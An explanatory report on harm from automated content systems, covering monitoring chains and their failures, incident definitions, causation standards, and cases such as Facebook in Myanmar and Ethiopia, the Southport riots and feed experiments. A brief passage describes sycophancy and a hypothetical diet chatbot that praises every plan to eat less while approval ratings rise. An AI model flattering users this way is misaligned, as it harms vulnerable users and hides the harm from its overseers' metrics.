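# Harm from automated content systems: documented cases and what monitoring missed

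## What automated content systems are and how they are monitored

An automated content system is software that selects, generates, alters or publishes media without a person approving each item. Examples include social network feeds, chatbots, image generators, machine translation of foreign-language posts, and programs that write and post messages from their own accounts. Platforms adopted such software because they receive far more material than editors could read. General-purpose AI systems have reached billions of users since ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

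A newspaper editor can pull a false or dangerous item before anyone sees it. An automated system has no such check, so protection depends on the tests that the operator (the company that runs the system) carries out before release and on what it monitors afterwards. Tests alone are not enough. They mostly take place in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

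### Four kinds of system

A ranking system uses data about a user to put a set of posts or videos in order. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses the term "recommender system". Its definition, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers any wholly or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to determine its order or prominence, including in search results.

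The social network X, formerly Twitter, combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform. It ranks them all by the predicted probability that the user will engage with them, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported in January 2026. *Transparency & content moderation*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes a simpler method for ranking its Explore feed, with factors that include recency, the number of likes, and compliance with the law and OpenAI's terms.

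A common design gives each predicted action a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply)

If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.20. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, perhaps because it makes people angry, scores 0.52 and ranks higher, without any measure of how either post affects the person who reads it.

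Chatbots and image generators produce new text, pictures, sound or video from a prompt, usually along with the earlier conversation and sometimes stored notes about the user. Monitoring a chatbot differs from monitoring a public feed because the audience is smaller. Thousands of people may see a harmful post in a feed, and any of them can report it. In a private chat, only the user sees what the chatbot wrote, and that user may be a child or in a crisis, and may like the response.

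Automatic summarization and translation systems turn text that a person has written into a shorter version, a headline for a phone's lock screen, or a version in another language. Readers tend to take the result for the original writer's work. Many never open the original or cannot read it, so they have no way to notice a mistake.

An agent that publishes by itself takes in an instruction or a standing goal, along with any text it retrieves while working. It then publishes a post, a reply, or an article on a website without a person reviewing it first.

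A single product can combine these kinds of system. A chatbot that replies publicly on a social network generates and publishes text in one step, and a ranking system may then show that text to millions of people.

### The monitoring chain

Monitoring means collecting and reading signals about what a system does after release. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An alarm for a server outage belongs to operations. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, came up in the workshops as a human factors issue. The list is broad enough that an operator can monitor a great deal and still collect nothing about harm.

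Monitoring that concerns harm is a series of steps, starting with a log in which the software records the output, the input that led to it, the time and the version of the system. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that investigators also need organisational records, such as changes to the design after release, the safeguards in force and the routes for approval and escalation (passing a signal to a person or body with the power to act on it). Fuller records make it easier to reconstruct a failure, but they also contain more information that users would rather keep private.

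The software computes a signal from the log. A signal is any measurement that may indicate harm, often the score of a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category such as threats. User reports and complaints are signals too. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. Its other tools include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Sidhu and colleagues describe a layered system among AI providers: fast filters screen each exchange as it happens, slower and more thorough classifiers check what the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the logs search for patterns that both have missed. These reviews are important because a single message can look harmless when the conversation around it does not, as OpenAI's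 *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges.

The next component is a threshold, the level of a signal at which someone must act. Setting it involves arithmetic as much as policy. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations involve a real plan to hurt someone. Even a classifier that flags 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 harmless ones, known as false positives. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, would be below 1%, and reviewers would have to read about 112 conversations to find each real case. If a higher threshold made the classifier flag 60% of the real cases and 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have only about 1,060 conversations to read, but 40 real cases would never reach a person. Sidhu and colleagues recommend regular recalibration to prevent alert fatigue, in which people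 who receive too many alerts stop giving them proper attention. But moving the threshold reduces either false positives or missed cases by increasing the other, so an operator needs a better signal to reduce both.

A person then reviews what has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says its trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and consider any pattern of behaviour over time, because automated tools may miss intent or nuance. They decide whether the activity breaks the rules, suggests that the user may commit violence, needs a more detailed human review, or can be dismissed.

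Someone with authority must act on that judgement. The action may be a restriction, such as a ban on an account or a block on a type of request. It may be a rollback, which replaces a released version with an earlier one. It may also be a referral, which alerts someone outside the company, such as the police, a parent or another contact. Each type of action has its own rules. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, ruled out police referral in self-harm cases at that time, for privacy reasons. A moderator who can ban an account usually can't withdraw a model, so when the same fault appears in a thousand conversations, moderators may handle each user correctly without anyone deciding what to do about the system.

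Finally, someone checks whether the harmful output has stopped, whether a banned user has returned, and whether the reviewer was wrong. Appeals are part of this check. OpenAI accepts them, tries to detect new accounts opened by banned users, and reports that it revises its detection methods and escalation criteria as it learns.

All of this is the company's own description of its procedure, and it includes no figures on how often the procedure works. Public commitments across the industry are often less extensive. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that about half included a dedicated structure for incident response and investigation. Published frameworks do not show everything a company does, so the survey is better evidence of what companies have promised than of what they do.

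### Where the chain breaks

Some failures produce no signal for monitoring to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Engineers have much less experience detecting harm to a reader's health or reputation than detecting faults in a running service, so the share of such harm that goes undetected is probably larger. In a hypothetical case, a news app translates a storm warning into a minority language and reverses its meaning. The company has no record of the error because nobody there reads the language and no software scores the translations.

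A signal may also measure something other than harm, such as user approval. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues held gave two reasons for this. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as with clicks and ratings. The other is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it as a target. High ratings may go along with good answers until engineers train the system to obtain high ratings. Suppose an update makes a diet chatbot praise every plan to eat less, and its most satisfied users are people with eating disorders. If its maker tracks the share of replies that earn a thumbs-up, it would see that share rise.

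Companies also record some signals that nobody acts on. Workshop participants complained that it is often unclear what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly, and that competition rewards speed over oversight. For example, a video platform might receive 300 complaints in a month about one dangerous stunt, but the complaints go to a team that cannot change the recommendations and never reach the team that can.

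Finally, a person may review the signal but misjudge the case, judge it correctly under criteria that are too narrow, or take a step that does not end the harm. A high volume of cases makes all of these failures more likely. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. For example, a reviewer might suspend an automated account for naming an innocent man as a wanted murderer, while nobody removes the copies on other accounts or tells the man.

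The right remedy depends on where monitoring failed. More reviewers would not have helped with the diet chatbot, because the only measure its maker used showed nothing to review. The platform already knew about the stunt, so a better classifier would have made no difference. A single case can also involve several failures, and a company that fixes the most visible one may leave the others in place.

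### Incidents, hazards and misuse

The most widely used definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Hate speech and disinformation count as harm to rights.

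An AI hazard, by contrast, could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is therefore a hazard. Dangerous medical advice from a chatbot is a hazard if the user ignores it, but an incident if the user follows it and falls ill. The line is harder to draw for mental harm. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's introduction to the definitions, acknowledges that such harm can be less tangible and harder to quantify than an injury.

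The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged harms and near misses, so its totals and the OECD's count different things. This report uses "incident" more narrowly than either, to mean an event in which a deployed system contributed to harm.

Some harm is a standing condition, meaning that it continues across a large population without a distinct event. If a feed makes millions of users slightly more anxious over five years, the harm has no clear start date and no single user can prove it. The OECD's wording can cover such harm, since a "circumstance" can qualify and small incidents can add up to a serious one, but a log of separate dated entries does not capture it well. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases compiled from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. Incident counts therefore tend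 to make chatbots and image generators look worse, relative to feeds, than they are.

The OECD definition also covers intentional misuse, so it includes two situations that raise different questions. In the first, the system fails on its own, as when a summary accuses an innocent person though nobody asked for an accusation. In the second, a person intends harm and the system makes it easy, as when a user asks for a sexual image of a real colleague and the generator produces it. The user is to blame in the second case, but the operator still has to explain whether the request was foreseeable, why the software did not block it, and how long the misuse went on before the company intervened.

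This report does not cover deepfake fraud, in which a criminal uses generated media that imitates a real person's face or voice. The criminal picks the victim, checks the recording and sends it, so a person has approved the item. The harm occurs in a phone call or bank transfer that the generator's operator cannot log.

### Standards of causation

If someone comes to harm after using a system, that does not prove the system caused the harm. Three standards are in use, each with different requirements.

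Courts in negligence cases usually start with the "but for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The claimant must normally show that, more likely than not, it would not have. The test is easy to apply when an automated alert invents a crime that no other outlet has reported, because there would have been no accusation without the alert. It is very hard to apply to a suicide, because the person may have already been ill, had other troubles or found similar material elsewhere, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the system.

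Showing that something contributed to a death requires less evidence than showing that it caused the death. Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate unnatural deaths, can find that something contributed if, on the balance of probabilities, it played a more than minimal part, even alongside other causes. A coroner's conclusion is not allowed to determine civil or criminal liability, so a finding that online material contributed to a death does not make a company liable for it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's reporting framework makes a similar distinction, with reporters stating whether a system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

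A statistical effect across a population can be large even when no individual case can be shown to meet the "but for" test. Suppose that 10 million teenagers use a feed and that 12 in every 10,000 are admitted to hospital for self-harm in a year, compared with 10 in every 10,000 among otherwise identical teenagers who do not use it. The feed then accounts for 2,000 of the 12,000 admissions. Without further evidence about a particular patient, the chance that the feed made the difference is about 17%. All 12,000 families would therefore lose under a more-likely-than-not standard, including the 2,000 for whom the feed did make the difference.

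The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that the teenagers are "otherwise identical". Those who spend hours on a feed may differ from the rest in ways that also affect self-harm, and unhappiness may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result. The best way to deal with this is to assign people at random to use the feed or not, but researchers can seldom do that for long or with children at risk.

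Trends are also easy to misread. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish total harm from exposure, the opportunities for harm to occur. If use of a system triples while harm doubles, harm per use has fallen by a third, even though more people are suffering. Incident counts also rise when journalists pay more attention, even if neither total harm nor exposure has changed.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these systems comes from parties with very different interests and levels of access to them. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well each can show that a system contributed to a particular harm.

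| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Court finding | What happened and what caused it, after both sides have tested the evidence | Covers the case before the court, often years later |
| Official finding by a coroner, regulator or inquiry | What happened, what the company knew and which duties it neglected, often from internal records | A regulator can find a breach of the rules without finding that anyone was hurt |
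| Company admission | What the system did, and when staff knew | The company chooses what to disclose, and seldom measures the effect on people |
| Outside estimate or test | What the system shows to test accounts; the likely scale of a problem; in a randomised experiment, an average effect | Cannot settle what happened to one person |
| Allegation | What a claimant, witness or former employee asserts, with any logs that others can check | Proves nothing until someone tests it |

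Which evidence is strongest depends on the question. A good randomised experiment is better evidence of an effect on a population than any judgment about one family. An allegation that quotes a chat log word for word can be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote but weak evidence of why the user died, and the claimant's lawyers chose which passages to quote. When a company settles a lawsuit, the allegations remain untested.

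Outside estimates vary most in quality. Mengesha and colleagues grade them in four tiers: direct measurement from an authoritative source, a figure combined from partial sources, a range given by experts, and abstention. They abstain when the experts cannot agree or when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They treat abstention as a finding about the evidence, which leaves open whether the harm is large or small.

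## Engagement-ranked feeds and violence in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Southport

Investigators, campaigners and claimants have linked engagement-ranked feeds to the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, a killing during Ethiopia's civil war, and riots in England after the murder of three girls in Southport. People wrote the hateful posts in all three cases. The platforms are accountable for the posts they left online and for how much further their ranking spread them. There is much stronger evidence about what they left online than about the effect of ranking.

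### How Facebook weighted engagement

Because a post's score is a weighted sum, changing the weights alone can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 3% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first. If the weight of a comment rises to 15, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.78, so B ranks first. B outranks A whenever a comment has more than 1.75 times the weight of a like.

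In early 2018, Facebook began to rank posts for what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises leaked company documents that give a like 1 point, a reshare 5 and a text comment 15 to 30. The reshare and comment values date from January 2018, and Facebook has adjusted its formula many times. Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had five times the weight of a like until 2020, when the company cut their weight to one and a half times that of a like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. A 2019 proposal to reduce the weight had fallen through at the last moment.

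This sum counts hostile comments the same as friendly ones. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the new ranking in 2018, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal (2021) reviewed. He pointed to a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's news videos and articles on self-care, meanwhile, had trouble spreading. Readers who objected to a post could therefore help to promote it, and publishers could see which kind of post did well.

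A Facebook spokeswoman defended the change, telling CNN in a report carried by KEYT that likes, comments and shares had counted in ranking before 2018 too, and that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested various versions. According to an internal note from December 2017, staff put the first version together in just over a month. The Hill reports that Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that an integrity team was there to track and reduce the abuse. The company was relying on monitoring after release to catch any harmful content the weights encouraged, which was a weak safeguard in countries whose languages its software could barely process.

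### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The United Nations had set up a fact-finding mission on the country earlier that year. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). He also said that incitement there went largely unchecked, in remarks that Global Voices reproduced.

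The mission was more careful about cause in its report that August. CyberScoop reported that the mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people who wanted to spread hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It also found that the company's response had been slow and ineffective, although it had improved in recent months. The mission did not say how much violence the posts had produced, and it called for an independent investigation of that question.

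Facebook conceded most of the criticism of its response. On the day the report appeared, it said it had been "too slow to act", according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). It also banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, along with the army's television network and dozens of pages and accounts that almost 12 million people followed. Later in 2018 the company published an assessment it had commissioned from BSR, a business and human rights consultancy. According to Facebook's summary, which Columbia Journalism Review quotes, BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite offline violence. BSR also thought that Facebook alone could not bring about the wider changes Myanmar needed, and it credited the company with taking the right corrective steps. Because Facebook paid for the assessment and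 wrote the summary, the favourable findings deserve some caution. The admission that it had not done enough is more credible, since the company had no interest in making it up.

Facebook acknowledged in a statement reproduced by Gizmodo that Myanmar was the only country with a large online presence that had not standardised on Unicode, the international system for encoding text. Many phones there used a rival encoding, so the same sentence could reach Facebook's software as two different strings of characters. A classifier trained on text in one encoding could miss hate speech in the other. By late 2018 the company had brought in 99 native speakers to help write and enforce its rules.

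According to its own figures, Facebook found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017 before users or outside groups reported it. The share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when the company acted on about 64,000 items.

That is an improvement in detection, but the percentage covers only material Facebook acted on. If users published 1,000 hateful posts, and Facebook found 63 itself and learned of 37 more from user reports, it would announce a rate of 63% while 900 posts stayed up. Only an independent search can find the posts Facebook missed. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes one that found 612 posts of actionable hate speech on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok over a year.

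The UN mission's request for a further investigation suggests that nobody outside Facebook had measured how much ranking added to the harm in Myanmar. The army used Facebook for years to spread hate propaganda and false news, according to a New York Times investigation that Transcend discusses. People who followed the army's pages would have seen some of this material even in a feed sorted by date. The 2018 weights cannot explain the expulsions, since Facebook introduced them several months after the army's campaign had begun. The earlier formula also rewarded likes, comments and shares, so it may well have favoured inflammatory posts. The case against Facebook in Myanmar rests mainly on moderation. The company had a dominant position in a country where it could not read much of what it distributed, and it left the army's accounts in place until the UN report came out.

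### Ethiopia

A lawsuit in Kenya over the death of Meareg Amare concerns Facebook's ranking. Meareg, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in Ethiopia's Amhara region. From November 2020 to November 2022, Ethiopia's federal government fought a civil war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). In October 2021, Facebook users falsely identified Meareg as a supporter and funder of Tigrayan militants and published his university department and home address, according to Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*.

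Other users called Meareg a snake. Gathimba (2026) recounts in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that some complained the posts would only warn him and urged readers to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and the company did nothing (Karmi, 2026, *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world*). No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, better detection would have made no difference, because the company already had reports about a named man whose address was public. Facebook needed someone with the power to delete the posts to read those reports and understand the danger in time.

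Facebook had earlier warnings about Ethiopia in general. Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels through which Ethiopian civil society could report dangerous material. Meta, Facebook's owner, had a "trusted partner" programme for local organisations. Gathimba cites Ethiopian members who said the company was complacent about their reports, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Meta says it invests heavily in moderation and works with people who have local expertise. The partners' complaints suggest that a reporting channel is of little use if the staff who receive the reports cannot judge them, but the complaints come from people who wanted posts removed and do not show how many reports Facebook handled well.

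#### Moderation and language coverage

Much of the human review for the region took place in Nairobi, where Meta had subcontracted its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa to the company Sama. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator there, sued both companies in 2022 over irregular pay and inadequate mental health support, among other complaints. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the hub, with the loss of more than 200 jobs, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The Ethiopian claimants want the court to make Meta employ enough moderators who know the languages and the local context.

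Automated review also had gaps that directly affected ranking. Facebook had removed a term from its scoring of civic and health posts as a safeguard against misinformation. The term accounted for the further engagement that a reshared post would draw. An undated internal Facebook post proposed removing it for all posts, because the classifier that identified civic content had poor coverage in many "At-Risk Countries". Civic posts that the classifier missed were still scored with the riskier formula.

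In the proposal, Facebook staff described the effect on misinformation as proven and planned an experiment to track inflammatory content alongside the company's growth measures. A colleague pointed out that the data on long chains of resharing came only from the US and asked whether there was any from the countries in question. The document is good evidence that Facebook's staff thought a ranking term helped misinformation spread. It also shows how little they could measure in the countries that worried them most.

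#### The case in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights organisation, filed the lawsuit against Meta in December 2022. Fisseha is a legal adviser at Amnesty International whom Facebook posts had falsely accused of working for the TPLF. The claimants allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts during the war. They want a formal apology and a restitution fund of 250 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $2 billion, according to Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement*. Amnesty has published its own report on Meta's conduct in Ethiopia, but it is an interested party in the case and has made submissions supporting the claimants, so it is not a neutral source.

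Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it is not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in US courts. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi refused to strike out the case, as allAfrica's *Ethiopia* reported. The court had jurisdiction because the review centre in Nairobi was still operating when the claimants filed.

The ruling settles only where the claim can go ahead, not whether it is true. As of August 2026, the main case had not been heard. The court's next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was to deal with Meta's objections to new evidence from the claimants. Mereja Media's *Meta returns to Kenya’s High Court on Thursday over claims that Facebook* notes that the allegations remain undecided.

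Proving that the posts contributed to the killing would be easier than proving that ranking did. The address, the accusation and the calls to act quickly all appeared within weeks of the murder. Meta could reply that, in a city at war, colleagues and neighbours already knew that the professor was Tigrayan and where he lived. To prove that ranking contributed, the claimants would also need evidence that the killers, or people who encouraged them, saw the posts because Facebook's software placed them in their feeds. They might instead have followed the accounts that published the posts, or received a link from a friend. Only Facebook is likely to hold records that could show which happened. If the court finds that Meta ignored the son's reports, it may not need to decide whether ranking contributed, because leaving the posts online would be a failure regardless of how they were ranked.

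### Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old stabbed three girls to death at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Restrictions on naming a minor and on prejudicing a trial limited what the police could say about him, and within hours a false story about him was spreading. The following evening a crowd attacked the local mosque, and riots spread to other towns over the next week.

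*From rumours to riots* (2024) traces the false story about the Southport attacker from its start. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that tracks extremism, published it two days after the murders. A man who said his children had been at the class claimed on LinkedIn that the attacker was a migrant. An X user shared a screenshot, added an invented Arabic name, and claimed that the attacker was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. Channel3 Now, a website that presents itself as a news outlet, then put the name in an article. The site had fewer than 3,300 followers on X (Full Fact, 2024), but accounts with much larger audiences cited it, including one with 2.8 million followers. The police said around midday on 30 July that the name was false. By 3pm, over 18,000 X accounts had mentioned it more than 30,000 times.

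All of that could have happened in a feed sorted by date, but the platforms' software also suggested topics, searches and accounts connected to the false story. X listed the false name under "Trending in the UK", in a panel that suggests topics to users who have not searched for them. TikTok suggested a query about the man's arrest to people who typed "Southport" into its search bar, under the heading "Others searched for". ISD took its screenshot from X before the police denial and its screenshot of the TikTok suggestion about nine hours after it. X's search results for "Southport" also recommended the account of Laurence Fox, an actor turned activist who had responded to the false story by calling for Islam to be removed from Britain.

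These screenshots are the clearest evidence of automated promotion in the cases discussed here because they show directly what the software displayed, though not how many people saw it.

*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, cites an outside estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so a single user can account for hundreds. The report also repeats a press figure of 1.7 billion people for the false name's "potential reach". That figure, about 25 times the population of the UK, adds up the followers of every account or page where the name appeared, so it is a poor estimate of how many people read it.

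#### The platforms' crisis response

X, Meta, TikTok and Google told the committee that they had set up crisis protocols and removed material that broke their rules. Meta removed 24,000 posts for violence and incitement and another 12,000 for hate speech. TikTok said more than 100 people worked around the clock in a command centre. X reported action on tens of thousands of items. These figures do not include how many harmful posts stayed up, or how many people saw the removed posts before the companies took them down.

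Timing matters more than volume in a crisis. Meta designated the riots under its crisis policy on 5 August, a week after the murders and six days after the attack on the mosque (the committee's report misprints the year as 2025). X and TikTok gave no date. TikTok said it removed the false name from its search suggestions on the evening it appeared there and from its search results the next day. It said it would have liked to react faster but had concentrated on moderating videos. TikTok was therefore checking what users had uploaded while its own software was producing the false suggestion.

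TikTok had removed the name but had not fixed its search suggestions. When ISD (2025) repeated the search for "Southport" on 4 December 2024, the first suggestion was "southport cover up", and the first video recommended under that query alleged a cover-up.

X relied partly on Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear under misleading posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 1,060 posts that five prominent accounts published during the unrest and found a note on 0.1% of them, or about one post. The group chose the accounts for their harmful or misleading posts, and some of the posts expressed opinions that no fact-check could correct, but this is still very low coverage. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found that Meta had wrongly left up three posts that users had reported for hate speech and incitement.

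The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the companies' responses inconsistent and inadequate. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was milder in October 2024, writing that most services acted rapidly but unevenly. One of its officials later told the committee that companies do not respond to such events sufficiently, consistently or effectively. The committee also thought that the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on online harm, would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force, because it does not cover most misinformation. The minister responsible disagreed, arguing that the Act would have let Ofcom insist on the removal of illegal posts. MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 and the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

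#### Did the feeds cause the riots?

The committee concluded that online activity, including amplification by recommendation algorithms, played a key part in driving the violence. This was a political judgement informed by four oral evidence sessions and more than 80 written submissions. The committee did not examine platform logs or compare places with more and less exposure to the false claims. Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, told Full Fact that misinformation had an important role but that the causes were a complicated mix.

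The far right used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate and incite violence. Engagement ranking does not determine what appears in these groups, but public recommendations can still lead people to join them. Munk's *When lies go viral* describes a loop in which false posts fuelled violence and users then recirculated the violence as proof that the posts had been right. The account is plausible, but it rests on a qualitative reading of 40 secondary sources, which cannot measure how strong the loop was.

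The evidence supports a finding that the platforms' software contributed to the spread of the lie. X's trending panel showed a false name to people who had not asked about it. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants warned the committee against blaming social media alone, saying that X carried the message and nobody would blame a carrier pigeon. He was right that hostility towards Muslims and migrants already existed, but the comparison overlooks the trending panel, which spread the name well beyond any intended recipient. It remains unknown whether the riots would have happened without the software's contribution, or how large they would have been.

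### What experiments on feeds can settle

Unlike case studies, experiments can show what would have happened under a different ranking, at least for the outcomes they measure. During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta to switch some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The switch had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Defenders of ranked feeds can fairly cite this result, but the participants had already used the ranked feed for years. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the studies could not show whether the algorithm had shaped participants' views before the experiment began.

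Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the US to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Because X lets users choose between the two, the researchers didn't need the company's help and could study people who had previously used either feed. Those who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable.

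Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, the researchers think this is because people had followed new accounts while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. This could also explain the result from 2020, since a chronological feed still shows posts from every account that the old ranking led someone to follow. The effect did not extend to self-reported partisanship, which may mean that party identity takes longer than seven weeks to change.

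*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes another experiment on X, which left the algorithm on and changed what the feed favoured. A browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed each time a participant loaded it. Each batch had 35 posts, including five advertisements. A classifier picked out the political posts, and a server reordered them by how much hostility towards political opponents they contained, with the order depending on the participant's group. This changed affective polarization, or how participants felt about the other party. The test comes closer to the question about weights because it compares two rankings rather than a ranked feed with an unranked one. It also shows that outsiders can study a feed without the platform's permission, at least on a desktop browser.

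None of these experiments measured violence, and an average effect on attitudes is a poor predictor of it. If a feed turned one user in 20,000 into a rioter, it would produce 500 rioters among 10 million users, enough to overwhelm the police in several towns. A sample of 4,965 users would include, on average, only about 0.25 rioters. The experiment would detect nothing, and a report of no effect on the average user would be accurate.

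An experiment that changes one person's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. Meareg Amare's safety depended on what other people in Bahir Dar were reading, not on his own feed. Publishers do not change their behaviour for a few thousand participants either. If a formula rewards angry comments, as Peretti complained, some publishers will produce more material that provokes them, and users with chronological feeds will see it too. Only changing the feed for a whole country or network would reveal this part of the effect.

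Conditions also differed between countries. The US participants had many other sources of news, and Facebook had better data and better classifiers for English. In Myanmar, most users knew no internet beyond Facebook. In Ethiopia, according to the Oversight Board's expert briefings in 2021, the national media hardly covered the areas in conflict, so people used Facebook to find out what was happening there. A false accusation is more dangerous where readers cannot check it and armed men are willing to act on it. Because of these differences, the positive results from X do not prove that ranking caused deaths in either country. A shift of about five points in American opinions on inflation or Trump is weak evidence about the causes of a murder in Bahir Dar.

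Better evidence would have to come from the companies. They can tell from their logs whether a view came from a followed account, a recommendation, a trending panel or a shared link, and they can vary the ranking weights across a whole region to see what happens to inflammatory posts. In August 2026, X released much more of the code behind its "For You" feed, including the parameters that weigh different signals, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying bad actors could use them to evade moderation. Researchers can use the release to study how X ranks posts now, but they would need the company's records from July 2024 to find out how many people first saw the false name because X's software recommended it.

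## Recommendations of self-harm and dangerous content to children

A feed can harm the person who reads it even if nobody else acts on what it shows. The best-documented cases concern children and teenagers: a London inquest into the death of a 14-year-old, a Pennsylvania lawsuit over the death of a 10-year-old, and a series of US trials over the design of social media.

### How personal recommendations narrow a feed

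If a girl watches a video to the end, saves it or shares it, a ranking system raises its estimate of her interest in similar videos and shows her more of them. If she responds to those the same way, the system raises its estimate again.

Suppose a feed shows a girl 100 posts a day, two of them about depression, and the software adjusts the mix each day in proportion to the posts she finished. If she is twice as likely to finish a depressive post as any other, the ratio of depressive posts to the rest doubles daily. She would see about 4 on the second day, 14 on the fourth and 57 on the seventh. Real systems add variety and limit some topics, so the growth is usually slower and stops earlier, but the share of depressive posts still rises. The software also counts a finished video the same way whether she watched it because it described how bad she felt or because she enjoyed it.

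Moderation is badly suited to this problem because moderators and classifiers mostly judge posts one at a time. A post in which someone writes that they feel hopeless may break no rule, and removing it could cut its author off from help. But seeing forty such posts in an evening could harm a depressed child, even if the company reviewed each one separately and was correct to approve it.

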